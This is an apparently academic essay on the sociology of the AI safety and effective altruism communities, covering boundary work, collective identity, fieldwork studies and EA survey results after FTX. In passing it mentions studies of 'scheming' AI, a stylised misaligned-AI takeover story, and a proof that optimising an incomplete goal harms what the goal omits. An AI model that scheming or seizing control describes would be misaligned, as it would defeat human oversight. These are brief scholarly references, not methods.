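Analysts also risk seeing interests everywhere, since almost any statement benefits the speaker somehow. Tyndall is the most convincing of the three cases because he changed his description of science when his opponent changed. If AI safety researchers described their field the same way to every audience and against every rival, Gieryn's theory would explain little about them.

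### Symbolic and social boundaries

In *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences*, Lamont and Molnár (2002) distinguish symbolic boundaries from social ones. Symbolic boundaries are the distinctions people make when they sort others into kinds. Social boundaries are unequal access to money, jobs and other opportunities, and they also appear in patterns of whom people marry and eat with. A symbolic boundary does not by itself create a social one, since a person can be called a pseudoscientist and keep their job. The anatomists' contempt for Combe was a symbolic boundary, and the closed lecture halls were a social one.

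Lamont and Molnár regard symbolic boundaries as necessary but not sufficient for social boundaries, because a distinction restricts people only once it is widely accepted. They cite a study of six American paper mills during technological change, where engineers and skilled manual workers did overlapping tasks. The engineers' scientific training became a way to separate the two groups, though the workers disputed it. Symbolic boundaries can also outlive social ones. After German unification removed the border, East and West Germans distinguished themselves from each other more sharply than before.

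In AI safety, a blogger who writes that someone is "not really one of us" draws a symbolic boundary, which becomes a social boundary if employers, donors and co-authors act on it. But infrequent co-authorship between two groups of researchers does not prove deliberate exclusion, because they may just work in different departments and attend different conferences.

Lamont and Molnár also suggest that symbolic boundaries may be more likely to turn into social ones when a group defines itself against a single opponent than against several. They offer this as a question for research and do not test it.

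### Boundary objects

People on different sides of a boundary can still work together. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how they did so at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, the heiress who founded and funded the museum, wanted to record California's wildlife before it vanished. Amateur collectors loved the outdoors, the university wanted prestige, and many trappers wanted only to be paid. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from breaking animals' skulls by hitting them on the head.

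These people could cooperate without agreeing about what the museum was for because they shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. California itself was one. The collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. Grinnell also gave collectors standard forms for recording each animal they caught. Collectors could fill them in without knowing evolutionary theory, and biologists could use the results decades later.

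A shared term can also serve as a boundary object. "AI safety" is an obvious candidate, since it means preventing extinction to some people and preventing everyday accidents to others. But Star later complained that scholars had focused on differences of interpretation and neglected the rest of the boundary object concept. *The American flag in context*, by Stoytcheva, discusses one of Star's examples, the American flag. For Star, it is more interesting to study the people whose work brings them together around the flag than to note that people interpret it differently.

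By that criterion, a standard test of dangerous capabilities would be a stronger example than a phrase that people merely argue about. A company could use the test to decide whether to release a model, a government to decide whether to intervene, and an academic to write a paper, even if they disagreed about the risk of extinction.

### Combining the two theories

Collective identity concerns who "we" are, while boundary work concerns who may speak with authority. A newcomer who lives with rationalists and has read all of LessWrong may belong completely but have no standing as an expert, and a famous machine learning professor may have plenty of authority on AI safety but want nothing to do with the community.

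Theories of collective identity and boundary work overlap, because boundaries are one of the three parts of Taylor and Whittier's account of identity. Lamont also extended boundary work to identity in a study of the French and American upper-middle classes, who judged people by their moral character as well as their money and culture. In practice, the theories differ in what an excluded person loses. Someone who no longer belongs loses companionship and perhaps a sense of purpose, while someone who loses authority finds it harder to get published, funded or invited to advise a government. In AI safety, the same few people may supply both friendship and grants, so a person can easily lose both at once.

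The theories lead to different expectations about two events that matter for the AI safety community:

| Event | Collective identity | Boundary work |
|---|---|---|
| An ally falls into disgrace | Members feel betrayed and argue about what the group stands for. The most attached stay, and friendships and habits outlast the label. | Spokespeople tell outsiders that the ally never represented the field, or that its ideas were not to blame. They do so most where money or credibility is at risk. |
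| A rival claims the same subject | Members define themselves by contrast with the rival, and keep their distance even when they have nothing to gain from it. | Each side claims the relevant expertise and stresses whatever the rival seems to lack. The dispute eases if cooperation becomes more rewarding. |

People may publicly disown a disgraced ally out of shame or to keep their funding, so a public statement alone is weak evidence for either theory. As with Gamson's expulsions, comparing what the same people say to different audiences is more informative. Condemning the ally just as strongly among friends would point to identity, whereas calling themselves effective altruists to one donor and avoiding the term with another would point to boundary work. The most useful evidence about hostility toward a rival would come from a period when the money or political attention went away. If the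 hostility persisted, that would suggest it had become part of the group's identity.

Both theories may be right about the same person, who can be sincerely ashamed and also worried about a grant. In that case, boundary work should explain the timing and wording of the person's public statements, and identity should explain which commitments the person keeps afterwards.

### An interested boundary can still be correct

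Edinburgh's anatomists benefited from excluding phrenologists, but they could still have been right about phrenology. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, tested it on brain scans of 5,724 people. They measured the curvature of each scalp at about 40,000 points and checked whether it was linked to facts about the person's life that roughly matched the faculties phrenologists described. For example, they used the number of sexual partners as a proxy for "amativeness", or sexual feeling. The researchers found no significant effects.

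The researchers chose some of these matches as a joke and had to drop about half of them because too few people fell into the relevant category. Their other main result is stronger because it does not depend on the matches. The shape of the scalp reveals almost nothing about the shape of the brain beneath it, so feeling the skull could not have worked even if the list of faculties had been perfect. However, they credit phrenologists with anticipating the modern view that different parts of the brain have different functions. The anatomists were right about the bumps, but judging phrenology only as a whole would have obscured this idea, which was worth keeping.

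Laudan argues that people should stop asking whether a belief is scientific and ask whether the evidence supports it. Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, replies that Laudan has confused two problems. Territorial demarcation divides work among fields, such as science and philosophy, and Boudry thinks little depends on it. Normative demarcation separates claims that deserve belief from those that do not. Boudry thinks this is worth doing because pseudoscientists have recognisable habits, such as explaining away every failed prediction.

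Arguments about membership in AI safety can easily confuse questions about the field's boundaries with questions about evidence. A university could reasonably use practical considerations, such as office space, to decide whether a study of biased hiring software counts as AI safety, but it would need evidence to judge whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. A critic who shows that safety researchers get grants by emphasising extinction has given a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but has not found a mistake in them. The same reasoning applies to the critic's own arguments, since critics may also receive grants.

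## Fieldwork and community writings: rationalist and effective-altruist identity

Melucci filmed activists as they argued their way to a common position. Research on the AI safety community relies more on its members' writings and interviews with them. Some researchers are critics of the community and others belong to it, which affects where they look and who will talk to them.

### How researchers have studied the community

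Shazeda Ahmed first noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that people interested in existential risk formed a tight cluster at AI events but weren't part of the mainstream. In 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money began to reach the community, Ahmed and four colleagues decided to study how the money would affect it. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed says they started with the FTX Future Fund to find out who worked on AI safety. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), examines four ways the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

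Starting with a donor helps identify a network but doesn't measure it well. Some of the fund's grants went to people such as computer science professors who, Ahmed says, used the money to get out of teaching for a semester and never looked into the ideas behind it. This approach can also easily miss researchers who did not need the money, and by 2026 most safety papers had no traceable link to the community. Ahmed is also a critic and had earlier worked at the AI Now Institute.

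Taillandier and her two co-authors approached the subject through philanthropy. Between 2016 and 2021, she interviewed 46 people involved in effective altruism, existential risk and transhumanism (the project of using technology to transform the human condition) in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. She later added 15 interviews on AI safety. The three also had more than 150 interviews about two other causes that effective altruists support, tropical diseases and cultured meat (grown from animal cells), which let them check whether a habit was specific to AI safety. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, by sociologists, draws mostly on documents.

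*Big Picture AI Safety* is an insider's study. Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts for it between March 2023 and February 2024, and FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, published the results. FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, was one of the 17. McLean looked for varied opinions, but also for senior people who were easy to reach, and everyone he asked took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

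None of the four studies used a random sample of the community, so they can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. McLean warns that if seven people expressed a view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it, because the subject may not have come up.

### How people learn to belong

Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and follows debates on web forums. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Real campus groups can be ordinary. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students sat near stacks of cheap pizza and chatted about their career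 plans.

Newcomers tend to read the same books. Ahmed lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books as the canon. Transformer adds *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction by Yudkowsky that many prominent researchers say influenced their decision to join the field. Newcomers also pick up abbreviations. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a LessWrong post, says that the field "emerged from the rat/EA communities", and its readers would know that "rat" means rationalist.

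For effective altruists, choosing a career is a moral decision. The website 80,000 Hours helps them choose by ranking problems by their importance, their tractability (how much difference extra effort would make) and how neglected they are, and then listing suitable jobs. Its AI listings have included jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government, so holding one of these jobs is only weak evidence that someone belongs to the community, and the reasons they give for taking it are better evidence. Ahmed points out that one of the standard reasons no longer applies, because AI safety now attracts too much money to count as neglected.

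Members also learn to state their beliefs as probabilities. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise Ahmed's findings on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people predict when AI will reach various milestones. The forecasts give people a reason to work on safety and help to recruit them, especially when AI advances faster than forecasters expected. The best-known number is p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. McLean routinely asked his interviewees for theirs. In *aog's Shortform*, aog, a contributor to the same forums, describes one cluster of organisations, including MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI, as united by high p(doom).

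The habit of asking people for their p(doom) has spread well beyond the community. According to Hendrix, the US senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums for theirs. Having a number ready may once have identified someone as an insider, but by the time of that forum it no longer did.

Some commitments are harder to adopt casually. People who take the Giving What We Can pledge commit to donating 10% of their income, and effective altruists also share houses and meet at annual conferences. Taylor and Whittier would expect a strong identity to shape daily life like this. But none of the four studies compares the home lives of self-described effective altruists with those of safety researchers who don't identify as such, so it is unclear how much of this comes from the identity and how much from being young and working in an expensive city.

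Prize competitions, the last of Ahmed's four sites, mattered least. They offer large sums to attract outside AI researchers to safety problems. Effective altruists also run contests for one another. In a discussion of *We should run more EA contests*, one of them worried that big prizes would tempt people away from more useful work.

Similar practices appear among the community's critics. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how three researchers who felt alienated from computer science found mentors with similar experiences and joined a group of critical scholars based at Stanford's school of education. One of them led a reading group on a paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres about the eugenic ideas they see behind modern AI. The three left hoping that such a community would help them become the scholars they wanted to be. Having mentors and set texts is therefore poor evidence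 that AI safety is unusual. Its job boards, forecasting sites and dedicated donors are more distinctive. At the Stanford workshop, Ahmed suggested that AI ethics researchers might learn from its community-building.

### Who counts as an expert

One of Taillandier's interviewees pointed out that hedge-fund employees had started GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and that Yudkowsky had left high school early. The interviewee concluded, "So, everybody is self-taught." Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists see being self-taught as a strength, because they trust a careful outsider with good methods to see what established experts miss.

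They did so first in global health. "Neglected tropical diseases" is a category that health campaigners created to attract money to illnesses overshadowed by malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, had a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and no experience with these diseases. In a 2015 analysis, he put malaria, tuberculosis and HIV back in, arguing that they were also underfunded. In Gieryn's terms this was expansion, because Dalton claimed authority over what counted as neglect.

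On AI, effective altruists at first deferred to the experts. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend MIRI for a grant, partly because few people who ought to know more than he did had endorsed it. Open Philanthropy reversed this decision in 2015, after Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky then argued that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. If he was right, the lack of academic support for MIRI was much weaker evidence against it than he had supposed.

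This was also an unusual kind of boundary work, because Karnofsky said that no existing field covered the subject instead of contesting a rival's claim to it. That was reasonable for superintelligence, which few academics had studied, but less so if "risks from advanced AI" included accidents, misuse and concentrated power, because engineers, lawyers and political scientists had been studying such problems for decades.

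Beliefs about expertise created dilemmas for individual researchers. A graduate student told Taillandier that the usual arguments for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He put his moral commitment ahead of these doubts and took up the subject after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much future people matter. A computer science professor who stayed away from AI safety said that "maybe if I were a better person" he would do more research on it, but that he would lose his funding and could not support as many students. He followed his interests and felt a little guilty about it.

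*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* describes a field with more conventional credentials. Its co-author networks depend on people with ties to both universities and companies. Researchers make speculative dangers tangible through experiments such as "microcosms", which reproduce a danger on a small scale, and "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can occur at all. Even so, employers advertise for safety staff without being sure what the work consists of. The sociologists regard this vagueness as useful because it lets very different organisations work together without first agreeing on what AI safety is.

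These accounts can be reconciled, since a field can have both self-taught founders and well-qualified staff. Taillandier and colleagues mostly describe how donors and early advocates decided that AI safety deserved money, while the sociologists describe the people who now do the research.

### Disagreement within the community

McLean concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. Seven of his interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the classic story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewees also disagreed about the community's mistakes. Some thought it had relied too much on abstract theory or put people off with strange and extreme views. Others blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies,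 or for campaigning for a pause.

So something besides shared beliefs about how AI will develop must hold these people together. They do all think existential risk from AI is worth worrying about, but McLean selected them because they held that view.

Members also draw boundaries within the field. aog contrasts the high-p(doom) cluster with a second cluster, around METR, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, that focuses on practical safety techniques for existing kinds of AI. The LessWrong post *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* goes further and claims that most of the field's work doesn't count. One commenter called this "counterintuitive and unnecessarily confrontational". He had in mind researchers who deliberately build misaligned models to study them, which he thought might be the best way to work on alignment.

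In Melucci's account, such quarrels are part of having a collective identity. People rarely argue about who is really doing alignment unless they see it as a shared project. They are also arguing about status and perhaps about grants, which is closer to what Gieryn calls expulsion.

### The norm against group identity

Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in that some of their best-known texts warn against group identity. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007), Yudkowsky argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting. He says this can happen even when the cause has no hidden flaw, because people ordinarily favour their own side. He compares the effort to air conditioning, which has to keep running for a house to stay cool.

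Just over a year later, Yudkowsky made almost the opposite complaint. "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" (2009) compares two fundraising appeals. At his childhood synagogue, members called out their pledges from their seats. When he asked a mailing list of independent-minded technology enthusiasts for money, the critics posted objections and the supporters mostly kept quiet, so the project looked less popular than it was. He concluded that people who pride themselves on disagreeing must also learn to agree in public.

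The two essays are compatible, since a group can cooperate without becoming a cult. But the second assumes there is an "our kind" and describes it as a crowd of atheists, programmers and science-fiction fans. This describes a social group, since good reasoning doesn't require liking science fiction.

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, put the norm in quotable form in "Keep Your Identity Small" (2009). He wrote that people argue badly about religion and politics because their opinions have become part of their identity, and that they would think more clearly with fewer labels. He allowed a possible exception for labels such as "scientist", which don't commit a person to any particular belief. Rationalists can claim the same exception because their name refers to a way of thinking, but the claim is weaker for someone who also makes friends in the group and adopts its vocabulary and views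 on AI.

The key text for effective altruism is Helen Toner's "Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)" (2014). Toner, who later sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, contrasts effective altruism with movements such as feminism, which make a claim about how the world should be. She sees effective altruism as the question of how a person can do the most good with the resources they have, and the causes it recommends as only its current best guesses.

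Some evidence supports this. Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming does after other researchers found serious errors in the underlying figures, and many effective altruists changed their minds about which cause mattered most. However, anyone who asks the question must already assume that they can compare very different kinds of good and should try to maximise the total. A socialist who asks it sincerely and decides to organise a strike may find few effective altruists willing to fund the strike. The movement looked like an ideology to some people who worked with it. A cultured-meat scientist told Taillandier and colleagues about "the amount of dogmatic thinking in EA", while admitting that its money had been useful.

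People can form a collective identity despite the norm, since under Polletta and Jasper's definition a person can have one without ever using the group's name. Distrust of labels can even become a trait that members share and use to distinguish themselves from people they consider tribal. This distrust may also have real effects. Effective altruists held a prize contest for criticism of their movement, and *What I learned from the criticism contest* raised a concern about an "information cascade" in AI risk circles, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it. A fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford told Taillandier that he hoped longtermism was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

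Essays and contests are weak evidence about behaviour, though. People may repeat advice because everyone follows it, or because hardly anyone does.

### Can refusing the label be a sign of membership?

In 2019, while doing fieldwork in China, Ahmed met people from the Bay Area who wore effective-altruist merchandise but said they did not really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. Ahmed has heard the same thing many times since.

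These people could not have been distancing themselves from the collapse of FTX, which did not happen until 2022, and they were unlikely to be hiding a connection they displayed on a T-shirt. They may have meant what they said, that they enjoyed the company and doubted some of the ideas. In that case they lacked the ideology but had at least part of the identity. Or they may have declined the name because they had absorbed the group's own norm against labels.

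Other refusals look more calculated. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on the community's forums advise one another to leave out or play down a project's link to effective altruism. Graham's advice cannot explain this, because someone following it should avoid all labels, even among friends. Someone managing a reputation needs to drop only the embarrassing label, and only in front of outsiders.

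Refusing a label such as "effective altruist" is evidence of membership only if members refuse it more often than comparable outsiders, or in a recognisably different way. Most people do not call themselves effective altruists simply because they are not. If accepting and refusing the label both counted as proof of belonging, nobody could ever refute the claim that someone belongs.

Several findings would count against the idea:

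- People who refuse the label turn out to have the same friends, jobs and giving habits as AI researchers who have never had anything to do with effective altruism.
- Newcomers refuse it as often as people who have been around for ten years. A learned habit should become more common with time.
- Insiders who read a set of anonymous refusals cannot tell which ones came from other insiders.

No study has reported any of these tests, and Ahmed's encounters are anecdotes. They show that some people decline the label while staying close to the community, as do those who call themselves "EA-adjacent", but these anecdotes do not justify treating a particular researcher's denial as evidence that the label fits.

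### Insularity and the case for a separate ecosystem

Outsiders and insiders both accuse the community of insularity, but their accusations are not always independent. For example, David Krueger and Adam Gleave both appear in Transformer's article on the subject and were among McLean's 17 interviewees.

The most specific complaints concern research. Specialists in natural language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, often ignore mainstream academic work and so reinvent existing methods. The article also cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers cared deeply about their subjects and read too much into what the apes did. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group of authors who already expect AI to go rogue could make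 the same mistake.

The community's defenders reply that it built its own institutions because universities would not have supported the work. Taillandier's professor expected to lose his funding, and Krueger recalls that academics used to dismiss alignment as fringe, both of which support this claim. Universities are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Gleave adds that academic computer science cannot pay for the computing power and engineers needed to train the largest models.

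This is a better explanation of why a separate ecosystem began than of why it continues. Naomi Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities usually gave for not publishing in the usual journals and conferences, and expecting rejection was not among them. The researchers said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

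Ahmed's paper came out of a similar situation. Its editors told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had been hard to publish because reviewers objected to criticism of the research community. They therefore organised a special issue of *First Monday*, for which the contributors reviewed one another's work in what one editor called a "supportive" process. If rejection by the mainstream justifies a separate venue for critics of AI safety, it also justified one for AI safety researchers in 2009. In both cases, friendly reviewers may miss problems that hostile reviewers would catch.

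One argument for openness at the Stanford workshop came from within AI safety. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a person who cares about several things but gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of them. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that keeps optimising this goal will eventually make the person's situation as bad as possible, because it takes resources from whatever the goal leaves out. Hadfield-Menell then extended the argument from one person's several concerns to the interests of several people, arguing that a system that ignores some people's interests will eventually harm them, rather than just fail to help them.

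Valenzuela and Harding read this as an argument for bringing underrepresented groups into the AI safety community. Members of the audience pointed out that the argument assumes the things people care about are independent of one another. It also shows only that a system must take everyone's interests into account. Researchers could try to do that with surveys or focus groups and remain just as close-knit, although they might be worse at noticing whom they had forgotten.

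Fieldwork cannot settle whether the community's beliefs are true, because learning a belief at a campus club rather than a university does not make it wrong. Researchers can, however, check whether anyone outside the community tests its claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, began to check this by examining ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

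The result is tentative. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. New papers also cannot cite replications that nobody has had time to carry out. Navaie is extending the study to at least 30 papers, with a second coder from outside. Showing that insularity is the cause would also require a comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers, where independent checks may be just as rare.

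## Surveys: who identifies with effective altruism, before and after FTX

A survey could show how many people, like those Ahmed met, stay close to effective altruism but decline to call themselves effective altruists. But most surveys of effective altruists measure satisfaction with the community and trust in its organisations, and seldom record whether respondents consider themselves members. They also miss most people who have left.

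### Asking people whether they belong

The most direct question about membership comes from the 2023 LessWrong census, an unofficial survey of the site's readers. Respondents could answer "yes", "sorta" or "no" to whether they considered themselves members of various neighbouring communities. For effective altruism, 28% answered yes, 35% sorta and 37% no. With only yes and no as options, the share counted as members would have depended on which answer the "sorta" group chose.

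The 2023 LessWrong census had 558 respondents. The number varies greatly with how hard the organisers promote the census, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020 and 279 in 2024, so comparing percentages between years is risky. The organiser, who goes by Screwtape, also wants to reach people at the edges of the community, and the invitation to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) explicitly addresses readers who think they are not really rationalists.

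Most respondents in 2023 had little contact with other rationalists. Sixty per cent had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 73% said that meeting people from the community was not part of their everyday life. But 12% said it was part of their life "all the time", and about 16% had dated someone they met through the community. Taylor and Whittier would look for a strong collective identity in this small group. When the census asked people to name other communities they belonged to, many wrote in AI safety, which surprised Screwtape, who had not thought of it as a community.

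No survey of AI safety workers seems to have included the same question. AE Studio, which does alignment research, came closest in 2024, when it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The alignment researchers were younger, more often male and less often politically progressive (55%, against 80% of the effective altruists). However, AE Studio gave the two groups separate questionnaires and limited the one for effective altruists to people who did no technical alignment work. As a result, the survey makes the groups look more distinct than they are and doesn't show how many alignment researchers are also effective altruists.

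The effective altruists in this sample expected the community to rate AI and other existential risks as its most promising causes, but on average they preferred global health and animal welfare. The exclusion of alignment researchers probably explains some of the gap. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a larger survey from the same year, in which about 70% of roughly 1,850 respondents gave AI risks top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than others did, so people who picture effective altruism as an AI movement may be thinking of its most active members. Respondents who favoured deferring to mainstream experts gave AI risks lower priority, which fits the movement's history of trusting self-taught outsiders on the subject.

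Ballan's figures come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities has run every year or two. There is no membership list to compare respondents with, so nobody knows how well they represent the movement. Less engaged people probably answer less often. Of the 2,078 people who took part in 2024, 26% were vegan and 20% vegetarian, far more than in the general population. Diet may be part of being an effective altruist for some of them, but others may have been persuaded that farming harms animals, which requires no attachment to the group.

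### December 2022: less trust, the same principles

The 2022 EA Survey was already open when FTX collapsed that November. In December, Rethink Priorities worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations respondents would rate, to add questions about the crisis. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 1,312 people answered them, including 300 who used a separate link intended mainly for people who had already finished the main survey.

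These respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, and also rated how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November. The average was 0.54 points lower after the collapse, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% reported a fall, 53% no change and 4% a rise. Two-thirds of the falls were of one point. A half-point drop in the average is not trivial, because people who would rate a voluntary community at 2 or 3 have usually left it, which limits how far the average can fall.

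Memory is unreliable here, since someone upset in December may remember October as happier than it was. Rethink Priorities therefore also compared people who had taken the main survey on different dates, and again found lower satisfaction after the crisis. Satisfaction fell at every level of engagement, so the decline was not simply a result of highly engaged people, who tend to be more satisfied, answering earlier. Willem Sleegers, one of the survey's authors, conceded in a discussion of the results that the crisis might also have prompted unhappy people to respond. Sleegers still thought it fair to blame FTX for the decline, because so many respondents said outright that FTX had given them concerns.

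Their concerns were mostly about people and institutions:

| Has the FTX crisis given you concerns about… | Agreed |
|---|---|
| organisations that run or fund the movement, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism | 58% |
| the community and its norms | 55% |
| the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| EA principles or philosophy | 25% |

On the last question, 66% disagreed. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, though the Centre came last of the three. Trust in individuals suffered more, with 31% having substantially lost trust in EA public figures or leaders other than those who worked for FTX or its sister trading firm. Respondents were split on whether the community should look very different as a result, with 39% in favour and 42% against.

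On the question closest to identification, 38% of respondents agreed that they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. Their answers don't show whether they were ashamed of the movement or worried about what others would think. Because the question specified "publicly", some who agreed may avoid the name at work but still use it among friends.

Rethink Priorities found that highly engaged respondents were no less likely than others to step back from effective altruism in public. They worried more than others about the organisations and their leaders, and less about the principles. These findings are evidence against a simple link between involvement and loyalty. They are not a strong test of the theory that attachment keeps people loyal through a scandal, because someone can work full time on an EA project without feeling much attachment to the group.

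Respondents who gave high priority to longtermist causes, which included AI risk, were less concerned on every question and less likely to say they would avoid being publicly associated with EA. Supporters of global poverty and mental health work were more likely to say they would avoid it. In the first weeks, people focused on AI do not seem to have led the move away from EA, at least among those still willing to take an EA survey.

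### A year later: dropping the name

Between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed the community again, mostly by emailing people who had taken an earlier survey. Only 398 responded. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 in the weeks after the collapse. Respondents whose earlier answers Rethink Priorities could trace had reported an average satisfaction of 7.4 in 2022, but the average they now remembered was 6.9.

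Either respondents misremembered, or they were thinking of a low point some months after the collapse, when more details of the fraud had come out. Rethink Priorities finds the second explanation plausible. The 0.54-point drop from the first survey also depends on memory, so either explanation is a reason to treat it as approximate.

Many respondents were still unhappy with how the movement had handled the crisis. Forty-six per cent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26% did not. Forty-one per cent agreed that "EA currently has a vacuum of leadership", while 22% disagreed. In the discussion that followed, Rethink Priorities played down the leadership result, because the wording was somewhat leading and generally dissatisfied people may agree with any complaint.

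FTX itself was no longer the main complaint. Of the 304 people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13% named it as a very important reason. More of them mentioned how the movement chooses its causes (22%), its leadership (20%) or its record on diversity and inclusion (19%), and 16% objected to too much focus on AI, existential risk and longtermism. Some of these complaints were years old, but FTX may have strengthened them by making people less willing to assume that the leading organisations knew what they were doing.

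The most useful results for a theory of identity concern what people had stopped doing:

| Change in behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped engaging with EA spaces online | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA | 6% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 6% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4% |
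| Stopped donating to EA projects | 3% |

People who had stopped attending, working or donating tended to be unhappy with the community, and those who had done one of these things were more likely to have done the others. But satisfied people also stopped calling themselves effective altruists, and people who had dropped the label were, if anything, slightly less likely to have withdrawn in other ways. So most of them do not seem to have been leaving the community.

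This supports the expectation that people drop a label that harms them before they drop the commitments associated with it. It also fits boundary work, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations because it had no question about where people had stopped using the name.

### The people who stopped answering

By the 2024 EA Survey, the crisis seemed to have had little lasting effect on satisfaction. The average was 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020, and Rethink Priorities did not consider the decline statistically significant. The 7.16 reported in the *EA Survey 2022* results combines answers from before and after the collapse, so comparing yearly averages hides the drop in between.

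Survivor bias can hide much more. Suppose a community has 100 members whose satisfaction averages 7. The 20 least satisfied, who average 4, leave and don't answer the next survey. The average among the remaining 80 is 7.75 ((700 − 80) / 80), so the community appears to have become happier even though no member's satisfaction has changed.

Much smaller losses would distort the real figures. If one in ten of the people who should have been counted in 2024 had left, and would have rated the community 4, including them would lower the average from 7.11 to about 6.8, a drop twice as large as the recorded decline since 2020. Recruitment also raises the average. People who joined in 2024 gave an average rating of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those involved since before 2010, so steady recruitment could keep the average stable even if every individual became less satisfied over time.

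The 2024 survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey. Some of the missing respondents may have left because of FTX, but others may never have seen the invitation. The LessWrong census lost half its respondents between 2023 and 2024, and Screwtape blamed a busy December and weaker promotion.

Angry people might instead be more eager to respond, which would bias the results the other way. One reader of the 2023–24 results argued against this. Compared with a year earlier, fewer people gave the community a 9 or 10 and more gave it between 3 and 5, but the number of 2s did not increase, and hardly anyone gave a 1. The reader reasoned that if satisfaction was falling generally, the lowest scores should also have become more common, unless the people who would have given them had left. Rethink Priorities replied that too few people had chosen the lowest scores to support the inference.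 The reader's explanation is still more natural, because people who have lost interest in a movement have little reason to fill in its surveys.

This affects the figures on behaviour even more than those on satisfaction. Only 3% of respondents in 2023–24 had stopped donating to EA projects, but someone who had stopped donating, left the forum and unsubscribed from the emails would almost certainly not have taken the survey.

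### What people did, and what the public noticed

Donation records and website traffic don't depend on who answers a questionnaire. In the discussion of the 2023–24 survey, the same reader pointed out that donations to EA Funds, which pools money for the movement's causes, had been falling for several years. The number of donors, however, rose until FTX collapsed and then began to fall. The movement's newsletter stopped gaining subscribers at about the same time, and in early 2024 the introductory page of effectivealtruism.org had its lowest traffic since records began in 2017.

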